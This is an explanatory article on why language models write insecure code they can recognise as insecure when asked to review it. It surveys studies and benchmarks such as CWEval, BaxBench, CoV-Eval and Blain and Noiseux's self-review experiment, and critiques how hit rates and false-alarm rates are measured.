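# Why language models write insecure code they can recognise as insecure

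## Recognising, repairing and writing secure code are different tasks

Large language models, which power coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, write code from a description in ordinary language. Much of that code works but contains security vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an attacker read private data, crash a service or run commands on someone else's machine. The same models can often identify these mistakes when a user asks them to review a program for security. The recognition-generation gap is the difference between how well a model identifies a flaw when asked and how reliably it avoids that flaw when writing code.

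When asked for a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in a newly allocated array, a model typically reserves the memory with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. The multiplication can overflow, although the line looks right and passes ordinary tests. If each integer takes four bytes and the computer multiplies in 32 bits, the product for n = 2^30 + 1 is 2^32 + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and starts writing a billion integers into them, so whoever controls n and the file can overwrite the neighbouring memory. Checking before the multiplication that n is small enough for the product to fit would prevent this. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), the solver-based study from which the example comes, found that a model will often flag its own finished program as vulnerable when asked to review it.

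### Four abilities

The claim that the model "knew" about the overflow all along could mean several things, and researchers test each with quite different inputs.

A model may be able to state the rule when asked about it in prose, without seeing a program. For example, it could be asked what a programmer must check before multiplying a count by an element size, and why. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), wrote 6,382 questions of this type from two public catalogues of secure-coding rules, OWASP's and CERT's. The questions cover what a rule requires, the reason for it, how to apply it, and whether it applies in a described situation. All have fixed answers, so a high score shows that the model recognises the rule in words.

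Spotting a flaw in given code is a second ability. The model must judge whether a program has a flaw, and sometimes identify its type and line. The prompt does not state that a flaw exists, but the request for a review makes clear that security matters. In the malloc case, the model has to identify that n comes from outside, that nothing limits it, and that the multiplication can wrap.

For repair, the model receives a program and a description of what is wrong with it, and returns a corrected version. Because the flaw has already been found, the model only has to choose a remedy and add it without breaking the rest of the program. For the malloc line, the remedy is one added condition. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) tests whether Copilot Chat can fix snippets that Copilot generated.

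A model that must write safe code unprompted starts with much less information. It receives a description of a function and must return working code. It has to notice that the task has security implications, recall the right defence, put it in the right place and keep the function working. Patir and colleagues point out that a model can fail at any of these steps. It may lack the rule, miss that it applies, implement half of it, or block the attack by breaking the feature the user wanted. A correct answer to the prose question shows only that the model knows the rule.

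### Naming weaknesses, and what a prompt gives away

Researchers label flaws with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The malloc line is an example of CWE-190, integer overflow. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where user input becomes part of a database command, and CWE-22 is path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. The types differ in severity and some contain others, so the number of CWEs in a test is a rough measure of the test's coverage. A CWE number also identifies a type of weakness but does not specify a fix. Validating input helps prevent many CWEs, while a single CWE may need several defences at once.

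A neutral prompt is a coding request that describes the function wanted and does not mention security. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coding tasks, keeps words such as "safe" and "unsafe" out of its task texts, including variable names. The tasks still have to include a security risk, for instance by stating that a web address comes from a user, because otherwise a secure and an insecure answer would not differ. Even in a neutral prompt, the list of imported libraries can affect how secure the code is. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) added a safe file-sending function to the imports of one prompt. In one group of CWEval's Python tasks, the imports instead point towards an unsafe loader for data files, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the samples inspected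 used it.

A security reminder is an added instruction to write secure code. It can be general, such as CWEval's "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability", or it can name the particular weaknesses to avoid. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *BaxBench*, a benchmark of web applications. They call the second kind unrealistic, since a developer who could list every weakness in advance would already have done much of the security work. Naming the weaknesses also makes the writing task much closer to repair.

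### How researchers decide that a program is vulnerable

Research measuring the security of machine-written code goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot generated for security-relevant scenarios. Any such percentage depends on who or what labels the code as vulnerable, and researchers have four main ways of labelling it.

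Static analysis tools check code against rules without running it. The usual choice is CodeQL, GitHub's analyser. It is practical for many thousands of programs, but it both misses flaws and raises false alarms. Peng and colleagues give the example of a CodeQL rule for badly checked web addresses. The rule looks for a few specific ways of comparing text, so it misses slightly different code with the same flaw and flags a secure version. De Moura and colleagues cite a comparison by the makers of SecurityEval, an older benchmark, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The literature on these tools is not much help in judging such errors, since 147 of the 246 papers surveyed in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) discuss no limitations of their analysers.

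Exploit tests run the generated program and attack it. A test might send a malicious file name, or use a time limit to detect whether an input exhausts the server. A successful attack proves that the program is insecure, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others, so Vero and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on security.

Solver proofs translate a suspicious line into a formula and use a program such as Z3 to search for values that satisfy it. For the malloc line, Blain and Noiseux ask whether any 32-bit n exists for which the product, after wrapping, is smaller than n, and Z3 finds one. But the proof covers only the formula, which may make the code look more vulnerable than it is. The formula puts no limit on n and assumes 32-bit arithmetic, whereas a typical 64-bit build would turn the same n into an ordinary request for about four gigabytes.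 Blain and Noiseux report that CodeQL flagged none of 90 programs with solver-proven flaws. CodeQL's blind spots probably explain most of that result, but some of the proven flaws may also be impossible for an attacker to exploit.

Human reviewers can consider context that no rule or formula covers. But their work is slow and depends on their skill, so researchers mostly use it to spot-check another method. For example, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) supplements its CodeQL labels with a manual review of 40 outputs.

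### Vulnerability rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and a reviewer, which may be the same model, either flags each one as vulnerable or lets it pass. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Safe programs | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| All programs | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The writer's vulnerability rate, v, is the share of generated programs that contain a flaw, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The reviewer's hit rate, h, is the share of vulnerable programs it flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe programs it flags, here 18 of 60, or 30%.

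A hit rate of 80% may reflect real understanding, but the hit rate alone can't establish that. A reviewer that flagged all 100 programs would have a hit rate of 100%, and only its false-alarm rate, also 100%, would reveal the problem. In the table, 18 of the 50 alarms are false, so a developer who followed up every alarm would be checking safe code in more than a third of cases. An experiment that shows the reviewer only vulnerable programs can measure h but not f. The difference between v and h is also not a valid measure of the gap, because v is a share of all the programs and h is a share of the vulnerable ones.

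Bad labels distort all three numbers. For example, the labels might come from a static analyser that missed flaws in ten of the 60 "safe" programs, and the reviewer might have flagged all ten. With correct labels, the reviewer flagged 42 of 50 vulnerable programs and 8 of 50 safe ones. Then v rises to 50% and h to 84%, while f drops from 30% to 16% because ten of the 18 apparent false alarms were correct.

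### CWEval and BaxBench

Much of the evidence on writing secure code comes from two benchmarks that use exploit tests. CWEval contains 119 tasks that cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, the model fills in the body of a function, given its name and inputs, a comment describing the intended behaviour and the permitted imports. One set of tests then checks that the function works, and another attacks it. Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions per task, one that works but fails the security tests and one that passes everything. Together, these solutions prove that the flaw is possible and that a programmer can avoid it while keeping the code working.

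BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues, tests whether models can write the whole server side of a small application securely. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a message board or a store for credit-card numbers, with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. Each task gives the model a precise specification of the interface. The researchers run the resulting application in an isolated environment, test its functions and then launch attacks that security experts wrote for the scenario. These attacks target an average of 3.3 CWEs per scenario and 13 across the benchmark. The researchers also search the application's database for secrets it should have protected. In the calculator scenario, the shortest way to evaluate a user's arithmetic is to run it as program code, but that also lets the user run any other code.

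Neither benchmark, in its standard form, includes a review task, so each measures the writing side alone.

Both test whether the same program works and is secure, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. Fu and colleagues found that a model tuned for security sometimes answered with comments and no code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) shows a hardening technique that left only the imports and the function's opening line. The older security rate counted such output as a success. Fu and colleagues' tuned model scored 71.91% on that measure, but 29.14% when the code also had to work.

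Fu and colleagues proposed two replacements. The joint pass rate (secure-pass@1, or func-sec@1 in the CWEval papers) is the share of tasks whose code both works and resists the exploit tests. Security among working solutions (secure@pass1) is the share of functionally correct programs that also resist those tests. If a model produces n programs for a task, of which c work and s both work and resist attack, the joint pass rate is s/n and security among working solutions is s/c. Some papers allow k attempts and report the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the n both works and resists attack, which is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this reduces to s/n.

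Patir and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on CWEval. They found that 68.9% of its programs worked, and 41.2% both worked and were secure. Among the working programs, which are the ones a developer might accept, 59.8% were therefore secure and 40.2% were vulnerable.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B, an older open model, before and after SafeCoder, a training method meant to make code more secure. Dividing their joint pass rates by their pass rates gives the share of working solutions that were secure, which rose from about 45% to about 48%. The joint pass rate fell from 13.76% to 7.37%, because the retrained model wrote working code only half as often.

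## Tests in which a model writes code and then reviews it

A direct way to look for a recognition-generation gap is to give a model its own program and ask whether the code is secure. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, a gap can't be the result of pairing a strong reviewer with a weak writer. Three studies between 2023 and 2026 used this method and reached conflicting conclusions. ChatGPT seemed to recognise most of its flaws in 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared to be unreliable reviewers in 2024, and five models caught nearly 80% of their own proven flaws in 2026. The two earlier studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old, but they show how much the result depends on the question the model is asked.

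### Questioning ChatGPT about its own programs

Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, asked a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for 21 small programs: eleven in C++, three each in C, Java and Python, and one in HTML. The longest had 97 lines. Each task could easily lead to a particular flaw, such as SQL injection in a program that writes to a database. The researchers never asked for secure code, because they wanted to imitate a novice programmer. They judged each program only on the flaw it was meant to test.

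Five of the 21 programs were secure at first. The researchers then questioned ChatGPT about the flaws in the other 16. Where they could build an input that triggered the problem, they told ChatGPT that the program behaved unexpectedly on that input and asked why. In other cases they asked whether the code was secure against a named weakness. Finally they asked for a more secure version, and they counted seven of the 16 programs as corrected. Their table includes among the seven a Java password generator that was secure from the start, so the true number may be six.

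Whether ChatGPT recognised a vulnerability depended on how much the question revealed. When the researchers asked whether a program that unpacked a user's zip archive was secure, ChatGPT said it was. When they asked about zip slip, where a file name inside the archive leads outside the intended folder, and zip bombs, tiny archives that expand to an enormous size, it said the program was or could be vulnerable to both. Another program checked passwords against a search pattern. Seeing a malicious input was not enough for ChatGPT to recognise the danger, and it did so only after the researchers named the type of attack. For a login program that stored passwords unprotected, a general question about good practice was enough for ChatGPT to acknowledge the problem and add proper password hashing.

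Khoury and colleagues write that ChatGPT "knowingly" produces vulnerable code in the case of the login program. The word fits that program better than the zip program, where ChatGPT answered the only open-ended question incorrectly. A question that describes the attack already gives the model much of what a review should find.

ChatGPT also failed to fix some of the flaws it recognised. For a file server open to path traversal, it explained the flaw and the steps needed to remove it, then added two checks that a beginner could get around. For a function that multiplied the numbers in an array, it identified the integer overflow and proposed a different number type, which an attacker could still overflow.

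The researchers did not count how many flaws ChatGPT recognised under each kind of question, so the study gives no hit rate. It also gives no usable false-alarm rate, because it included only five safe programs and the researchers did not ask the same questions about all of them. ChatGPT wrongly called one of the five vulnerable, a utility that strips backslashes from text. The researchers also note that earlier turns in a conversation change later answers.

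### A yes-or-no question about 484 programs

Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, used a fixed question instead of a conversation. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Code Llama and CodeGeeX2 each complete 121 Python tasks from SecurityEval, each built around one weakness. CodeQL, a Python scanner called Bandit and four human reviewers then checked each program for the weakness its task targeted. A program counted as vulnerable if any of these methods found that weakness. Of the 484 programs, 369 (76.2%) were vulnerable, with little difference between the models. The tasks are designed to provoke flaws, so the rate is a poor guide to how often everyday code is vulnerable. The researchers reviewed about 4,900 pieces of code in total, including later repairs.

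GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged all 484 programs, each in a fresh conversation. The prompt contained the number and definition of one CWE, and the model had to answer "True" if the code was vulnerable to it and "False" if not. The researchers did not use the other two models as reviewers because those models often answered with nonsense.

| Accuracy of the reviewer | GPT-3.5's code | GPT-4's code | Code Llama's code | CodeGeeX2's code | All code |
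|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.9% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 76.9% | 74.6% |
| Always answering "vulnerable" | 76.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 76.2% |

The bottom row is derived from the vulnerability rates, and GPT-4 scores slightly below it in every column. Gong and colleagues concluded that neither model could identify vulnerabilities accurately, which they attributed mainly to false alarms. They reported false-positive rates of 4.3% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4, which they called unacceptably high.

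By the paper's own counts, at least 108 of GPT-4's 123 wrong judgments were flaws it missed, and at most 15 were false alarms. The paper also calculates false-positive rates as a share of all 484 programs, although only the 115 safe ones could produce a false alarm.

Both rates can be estimated from the published numbers. GPT-4 had a hit rate of about 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% to 13%, while GPT-3.5 had a hit rate of about 31% and a false-alarm rate of 15% to 18%. The false-alarm rates are ranges because Gong and colleagues counted false alarms against the human review alone, but their main labels also treat as vulnerable four more programs that Bandit flagged. GPT-3.5 could barely tell vulnerable programs from safe ones, whereas GPT-4 flagged vulnerable programs at least five times as often as safe ones. Accuracy obscures this difference because three quarters of the programs were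 vulnerable.

These rates cover the code of all four writers and can't be calculated for GPT-4's own code from the published counts. GPT-4's accuracy on its own code was 74.4%, almost the same as its overall accuracy, so there is no sign that it was especially bad at spotting flaws in its own code.

Gong and colleagues did report such a blind spot when models repair their own code. They gave each model the 369 vulnerable programs and the CWE for each, and asked for fixed code. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 33.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 59.6%. Both did worst on their own programs, where GPT-3.5 fixed 28 of 92 and GPT-4 fixed 50 of 91. The researchers suggest that a model keeps using the programming patterns that produced the flaw.

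That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The success rates on code by the other three models were about 34% and 61%, only four and six points higher than on self-written code. With about 90 self-written programs per model, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The researchers also ran a version with up to five rounds of repair, in which CodeQL and Bandit reported the remaining flaws after each attempt. In that version, GPT-4 repaired 85.5% of its own flawed programs and 77.4% of those by GPT-3.5, the opposite of what we would expect if it had a blind spot for its own code.

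Given a single attempt at each, GPT-4 failed to fix 41 of its own 91 vulnerable programs even though the prompt named the weakness. For those 41 programs, at least on that attempt, noticing the flaw while writing would not have been enough to make them secure.

### Seventy of 89 proven flaws

Blain and Noiseux make the strongest recent claim of a gap in their April 2026 paper, which is also the source of the malloc example. They gave each of seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 prompts split equally among five categories. Their analysis tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate varied much more by category than by model. COBALT flagged 87% of the integer-arithmetic programs and 67% of those that allocate memory, but only 25% of those that use cryptography.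 The solver proved 1,055 of the findings, and the rest are unproven pattern matches.

The self-review experiment used an earlier, smaller collection of 250 programs, which five models wrote from 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of the programs, and the solver proved a flaw in 90. The researchers returned each proven program to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One review failed for technical reasons. In the other 89, the models identified 70 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable.

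Blain and Noiseux also tested a security reminder on the same 50 prompts, telling the models to follow security best practice, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The table shows its effect alongside the self-review results.

| Model | Own proven flaws caught | Vulnerability rate without reminder | Vulnerability rate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 66% | 54% |
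| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 66% | 58% |
| All five | 70 of 89 | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The reminder removed ten vulnerable programs out of 162. Authentication and cryptography improved a little, but memory allocation hardly changed, even though the reminder mentioned overflow. Mistral Large caught every proven flaw it reviewed, yet more than half the programs it wrote with the reminder were still vulnerable by COBALT's count. Each model wrote only 50 programs, so the rise for Llama 3.3 is a single program. The 17 to 19 reviews per model are too few to rank the models as reviewers.

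COBALT may also have mislabelled some of the code. It looks for allocations without an overflow guard, so if it missed a guard that a model wrote in an unusual form, the reminder would look less effective than it was. The only check on the labels in the paper is a set of seven runtime tests, so it's hard to say how often this happened, if at all.

Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the knowledge to find these flaws but consistently fail to apply it when they write code. They support this by comparing the 78.7% with the 55.8%. The comparison has several problems, and the most serious is that the models reviewed no safe programs.

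The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and Mistral Large's perfect score is as consistent with flagging every program as with real skill. The other four models let between three and six of their programs pass, but a model that flagged 75% of all programs, safe or not, would produce similar numbers. The paper also gives no separate count of reviews that named the proven flaw rather than another weakness in the same program.

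The two percentages also describe different programs. The 55.8% comes from 500 prompts and seven models, and the 78.7% from 50 prompts and five models, four of which were also among the seven. The difference in prompts is a bigger concern than the difference in models. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, ran exploit tests on code for 899 tasks and found that the task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained 6%.

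A fairer figure uses only the small collection, where in 70 of 250 cases (28%) a model wrote a program with a flaw that a solver proved, and later called that program vulnerable. Some of those warnings may reflect luck or a general tendency to call code vulnerable. The figure also excludes 72 flagged programs that had no proven flaw.

### The same overflow on a 64-bit machine

Even "solver-proven" needs some care. The malloc proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits.

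In C, `sizeof(int)` has the type `size_t`, an unsigned integer that is 64 bits wide on a typical 64-bit machine. The compiler converts n to that type before the multiplication, so the solver's value of n makes the program try to allocate about four gigabytes, not the four bytes in the proof. If malloc succeeds, the buffer can hold all the integers. If it fails, it returns a null pointer, and a program that doesn't check for one will probably crash. An attacker might exploit the crash or the memory use to take a service down.

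No other 32-bit value of n reproduces the problem. The largest signed value, 2^31 − 1, leads to a request for about eight gigabytes. The compiler converts a negative n to a number just below 2^64, and the product wraps to a value at most 2^33 below 2^64, so malloc refuses the request.

The flaw returns in full if n is a 64-bit number. For n = 2^62 + 1, the product is 2^64 + 4, which wraps to 4. The flaw also returns if the program stores the product in a 32-bit `int` before calling malloc. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a real overflow of this kind in the Lean programming language's runtime, which adds 24 to a requested size without checking that the sum fits into 64 bits.

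Whether a "proven" program is exploitable depends on the type of n, the target machine, and whether an attacker can choose n. These details also affect the hit rate, because a reviewer that correctly explained why a 32-bit n can't wrap on a 64-bit machine would be counted as missing a flaw, while one that repeated the textbook warning about malloc without checking the types would be counted as correct. Some of the 19 misses may be correct explanations of this kind. In addition, 22 of the 90 proven programs were in Python, where ordinary integers grow instead of wrapping, so those proofs must concern something other than plain integer arithmetic.

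Blain and Noiseux checked seven selected findings by running test programs, and six produced a fault or a successful attack. Two were heap overflows of the kind the proof predicts, which shows that the pattern can corrupt memory under their test conditions. One was an SQL injection that extracted every record in a test database. In another case, the memory checker reported only that the requested allocation was too big, as expected when the product does not wrap. These seven hand-picked cases can't show how many of the other findings are real.

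The founder and co-founder of Cobalt AI wrote the paper, and their COBALT tool supplies the labels. They conclude that formal verification of the kind COBALT performs should be a mandatory part of reviewing AI-written code in critical settings. Their stake in the tool doesn't make the results wrong, and they have published their prompts, results and scripts, so others can relabel the programs using exploit tests or human reviewers. Until someone does, the 55.8% is best read as the share of programs that one company's tool flags.

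### Why the 2024 and 2026 results disagree

The two studies disagree much less when compared on the same measure. Gong and colleagues (2024) reported accuracy, while Blain and Noiseux (2026) reported a hit rate, the share of flaws caught. GPT-4's hit rate in the 2024 study works out at about 70%. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o caught 67% of its own flaws, and the five models together caught 78.7%. These figures are close, considering how different the tests were.

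GPT-3.5 is the outlier, with a hit rate of about 31%. GPT-4 caught more than twice as many flaws in the same programs with the same prompt, so this difference comes from the model. All five reviewers in the 2026 experiment are newer than the GPT-4 version that Gong and colleagues used, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

The wording of the question also matters, though it could either help or hinder detection. Gong and colleagues named one weakness and asked for a one-word answer. Naming the weakness tells the model where to look, which helped ChatGPT a good deal in the experiment by Khoury and colleagues. But a one-word answer leaves no room to work through the code, and a model that noticed a different weakness would still have to answer "False". The open review in the 2026 study lets a model think aloud and mention anything suspicious, which should produce more correct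 detections but also more false alarms.

The flaws also differed. SecurityEval covers 69 CWEs in Python, some of which a reader can spot only by considering how a web application will use the code. The 89 programs in the 2026 study, about three quarters of them in C, had flaws that a solver could express as a formula. A model might reliably flag an allocation without an overflow check, which is a well-known pattern visible on a single line, and still do poorly at spotting a missing permission check.

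Finally, Gong and colleagues included 115 safe programs, so false alarms could lower a reviewer's score, which they could not do in the 2026 study. This made a modest difference for GPT-4, since most of its errors were misses, but it could make a large difference for a reviewer that flags safe code more often. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so they don't show how much each contributes. Benchmarks such as CoV-Eval, which score both detection and generation, at least give every model the same tasks.

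### Tests with newer models

*Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) is the closest later check of these results. It examined 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Static scanners flagged 114 files, and manual review confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them. In September 2025 the researchers asked three newer models to find and fix these vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 56 and fixed 42, GPT-5 found and fixed 44, and Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and fixed 43.

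This was not strictly self-review, because older GPT models had written the code for 31 of the flaws and users had supplied the rest. Of the 31 machine-written flaws, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 26 and GPT-5 found 23. That is about the same hit rate as in the 2026 self-review experiment, with more recent models and flaws that people had confirmed.

The more important finding is that all three models reported additional issues in every file they examined, including the 66 in which the researchers had confirmed no vulnerability. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each listed four CWEs for a file containing only one line, which prints a fixed message to the error log. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly judged a function to be safe but still added redundant checks.

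Belozerov and colleagues did not investigate whether the additional issues were real, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from their study. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article about the work, they explain that many snippets were incomplete and lacked the surrounding project, so even people found it hard to decide what counted as a vulnerability. Still, if any reported issue counts as a flag, these models flagged all 114 files. An open-ended request for a security review, like the one used in the 2026 self-review experiment, can evidently produce warnings about almost any code.

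A frontier model did less impressively when Rahman and colleagues asked it to pick the secure program from several candidates for the same task. It succeeded in 68% of cases, while picking at random succeeded in 54% of cases across their full set. They also had open-weight models audit programs the models had written themselves, including safe ones, and the small models failed.

Most of the available evidence on the frontier models of 2026 concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. Rahman and colleagues found that 6% of working programs by Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol failed security tests, compared with 24% to 60% for open-weight models. *SecReason* (2026) reports that the security failure rate for working CWEval programs ranged from 13.2% to 35.6% across six recent reasoning models. It also describes a model that reviewed its own draft without outside help and left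 the flaw in place, but one example can't show how often this happens.

The missing false-alarm rate matters more when fewer programs are vulnerable. A reviewer with roughly the rates of GPT-4 in 2024 would flag 70% of vulnerable programs and 12% of safe ones. If 76% of 1,000 programs were vulnerable, as in that study, it would raise 532 correct alarms and 29 false ones. If only 6% were vulnerable, it would raise 42 correct alarms and 113 false ones.

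## Benchmarks that score knowledge, detection and generation side by side

Two larger benchmarks give the same models several security tasks and compare the scores. CoV-Eval, from 2025, asks models to complete, repair and review code. KAUGE, from 2026, asks models questions about security rules and then tests the code they write. Both conclude that models know more about security than they apply when writing code. Their headline numbers support this only weakly, but some less prominent results are more useful. In particular, CoV-Eval's published figures let us calculate how often models wrongly flag their own code as insecure, which the studies of self-written code left largely unknown.

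### CoV-Eval's four tasks

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested four proprietary and 16 open models, all now several generations old. Its raw material came from the 2021 Copilot study *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which supplied 54 unfinished C and Python programs covering 18 CWEs, along with 1,084 labelled completions by Copilot.

In the completion task, a model is given a neutral prompt and finishes 324 programs: the original 54 and 270 more complex variants that GPT-4o generated. In the repair task, the model receives 477 of Copilot's vulnerable programs and the type of weakness in each. For detection and classification, it labels each of 531 programs as vulnerable or not and assigns one of the 18 weakness types to those it labels vulnerable.

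Mou and colleagues trained a small model, VC-Judge, to mark the completions and repairs. It receives a program and the one weakness that the task targets. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 74% to 78% of programs, depending on the task. The figure for the original 54 scenarios, which works out at 169 of 216 programs, may be too high, because the judge's training data included 216 labelled completions from the benchmark, possibly the same ones. VC-Judge also doesn't check for weaknesses other than the target, which Mou and colleagues found in about 8.3% of the programs they sampled.

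CoV-Eval does not check whether the completed programs work. Like most of the studies that Dai and colleagues reviewed, it measures security and function on separate datasets, so its percentages cannot be compared with joint pass rates.

By these measures, GPT-4o completed 72.84% of the programs securely and repaired 63.94% of the vulnerable ones. Its F1 score was 94.62 for detection but only 36.05 for classification. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. How often the completions were secure varied greatly by type of weakness. GPT-4o avoided SQL injection in all 18 scenarios that tested for it, but avoided integer overflow, the flaw in the malloc example, in only five of 18.

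Sixteen of the 20 models scored above 80 for detection. Mou and colleagues conclude that almost all the models are good at detecting vulnerable code but still tend to write it.

### The score for flagging every program

Mou and colleagues labelled 477 of the 531 programs in the detection task as vulnerable and 54 as safe. They kept only 54 safe programs so that "non-vulnerable" would be one of 19 reasonably balanced categories in the classification task. That is sensible for classification, but in the detection task it makes "yes" the right answer to "is this program vulnerable?" 90% of the time.

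The rest of this calculation uses the published figures, but Mou and colleagues do not report the result. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of vulnerable programs flagged, FP the number of safe programs flagged and FN the number of vulnerable programs missed. A reviewer that always answered "vulnerable" would have TP = 477, FP = 54 and FN = 0, giving an F1 of 954/1,008, or 94.64%.

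Two of the weaker models, Qwen1.5-14B-chat and ChatGLM3-6B, each scored 94.64, the highest score of the 20 models. Their hit rate was 100%, so they flagged everything.

GPT-4o also flagged almost every program as vulnerable. Its hit rate of 99.58% corresponds to 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs. Its F1 of 94.62% then implies false alarms on 52 of the 54 safe programs, a rate of 96%, since 950/(950 + 52 + 2) is 94.62%.

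This depends on which version of F1 the researchers used. They call it a "weighted F1 score", which would normally mean the average of the F1 scores for the vulnerable and safe classes, weighted by class size. On that measure, always answering "vulnerable" would score about 85. But the published numbers fit the ordinary F1 for the vulnerable class, because the hit rate and F1 together give a whole number of false alarms for all 20 models, to within rounding.

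A higher F1 score did not indicate better judgment. Mistral-7B-instruct had the lowest F1, 55.59, but it flagged 40% of the vulnerable programs and 26% of the safe ones, the widest gap of any model tested. That is still a poor result, and the estimate is rough because the test had only 54 safe programs.

The prompt may have encouraged the false alarms, because it told the model that the code might have vulnerabilities and then listed 18 kinds. In some of their prompts for judging completions, Mou and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to assume code is vulnerable, but they left this warning out of the detection prompt. They also list false alarms among the main challenges for current models.

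Some of the 52 alarms may have been correct, because the original labels concern one weakness per program, while the detection prompt asks about 18. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* describes a generated program with flaws beyond the one under test. A replication of that study, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), shows how narrow such labels can be, since its reviewers ignored the strength of the hashing algorithm when they looked for badly protected passwords. If the 8.3% rate of extra flaws applied here, four or five of the 54 "safe" programs would be vulnerable. The true number could be higher, but GPT-4o flagged all but four of the 531 programs, so better labels would not make this a good result unless nearly all the "safe" programs are vulnerable.

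*TOSSS* (2026) shows a model a vulnerable and a secure version of the same function and asks it to choose one, so a model that considers all code vulnerable gains no advantage. Guessing succeeds half the time. But the task is easier than reviewing a single program that may or may not have a flaw, because one of the two versions is always vulnerable.

CoV-Eval's classification scores are harder to inflate by flagging every program as vulnerable. GPT-4o classified 226 of the 531 programs correctly (42.56%). At most two of those 226 were safe programs, so it named the labelled weakness in at least 224 of the 477 vulnerable ones (47%), compared with about 6% for a random choice among 18 types. Some of the wrong answers may have been close, because the categories overlap. For example, CWE-119 covers memory-buffer errors in general, including out-of-bounds reads and writes, which also have their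 own CWE numbers.

Even so, naming the type of weakness doesn't require finding the flaw. Each program comes from a scenario that targets one weakness, and the program's purpose often reveals which one. For example, an upload flaw is the obvious guess for a program that accepts file uploads, whether or not the code has one.

Mou and colleagues also argue that models which classify flaws better write safer code. They base this on the 20 models ranking similarly on both tasks, but the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. ChatGLM3-6B was the worst at classification but completed 74.38% of the programs securely, slightly more than GPT-4o. The programs were not tested to see whether they work, so it is hard to know how much of that figure reflects secure coding.

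### How the models judged their own completions

In a smaller experiment, Mou and colleagues asked each model to review its own 324 completions. This comparison matters most for the recognition-generation gap because it includes the safe programs as well as the vulnerable ones. However, the published results appear to be mislabelled. Mou and colleagues report "vulnerability recall", which should be the share of vulnerable programs that each model flagged, but the numbers match the share of *safe* programs that each model correctly passed.

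For all 20 models, the reported recall matches the share of safe programs that the model judged correctly. VC-Judge considered 236 of GPT-4o's completions safe and 88 vulnerable. GPT-4o's reported recall of 63.14% equals 149 of 236, and no whole number out of 88 gives that percentage. Its reported accuracy of 66.98% means it judged 217 programs correctly in total. Subtracting the 149 safe programs leaves 68 correctly flagged vulnerable ones, so GPT-4o's hit rate was 68 of 88, or 77%, and its false-alarm rate was 87 of 236, or 37%.

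The table gives the rates for seven of them, calculated from the published scores for both experiments.

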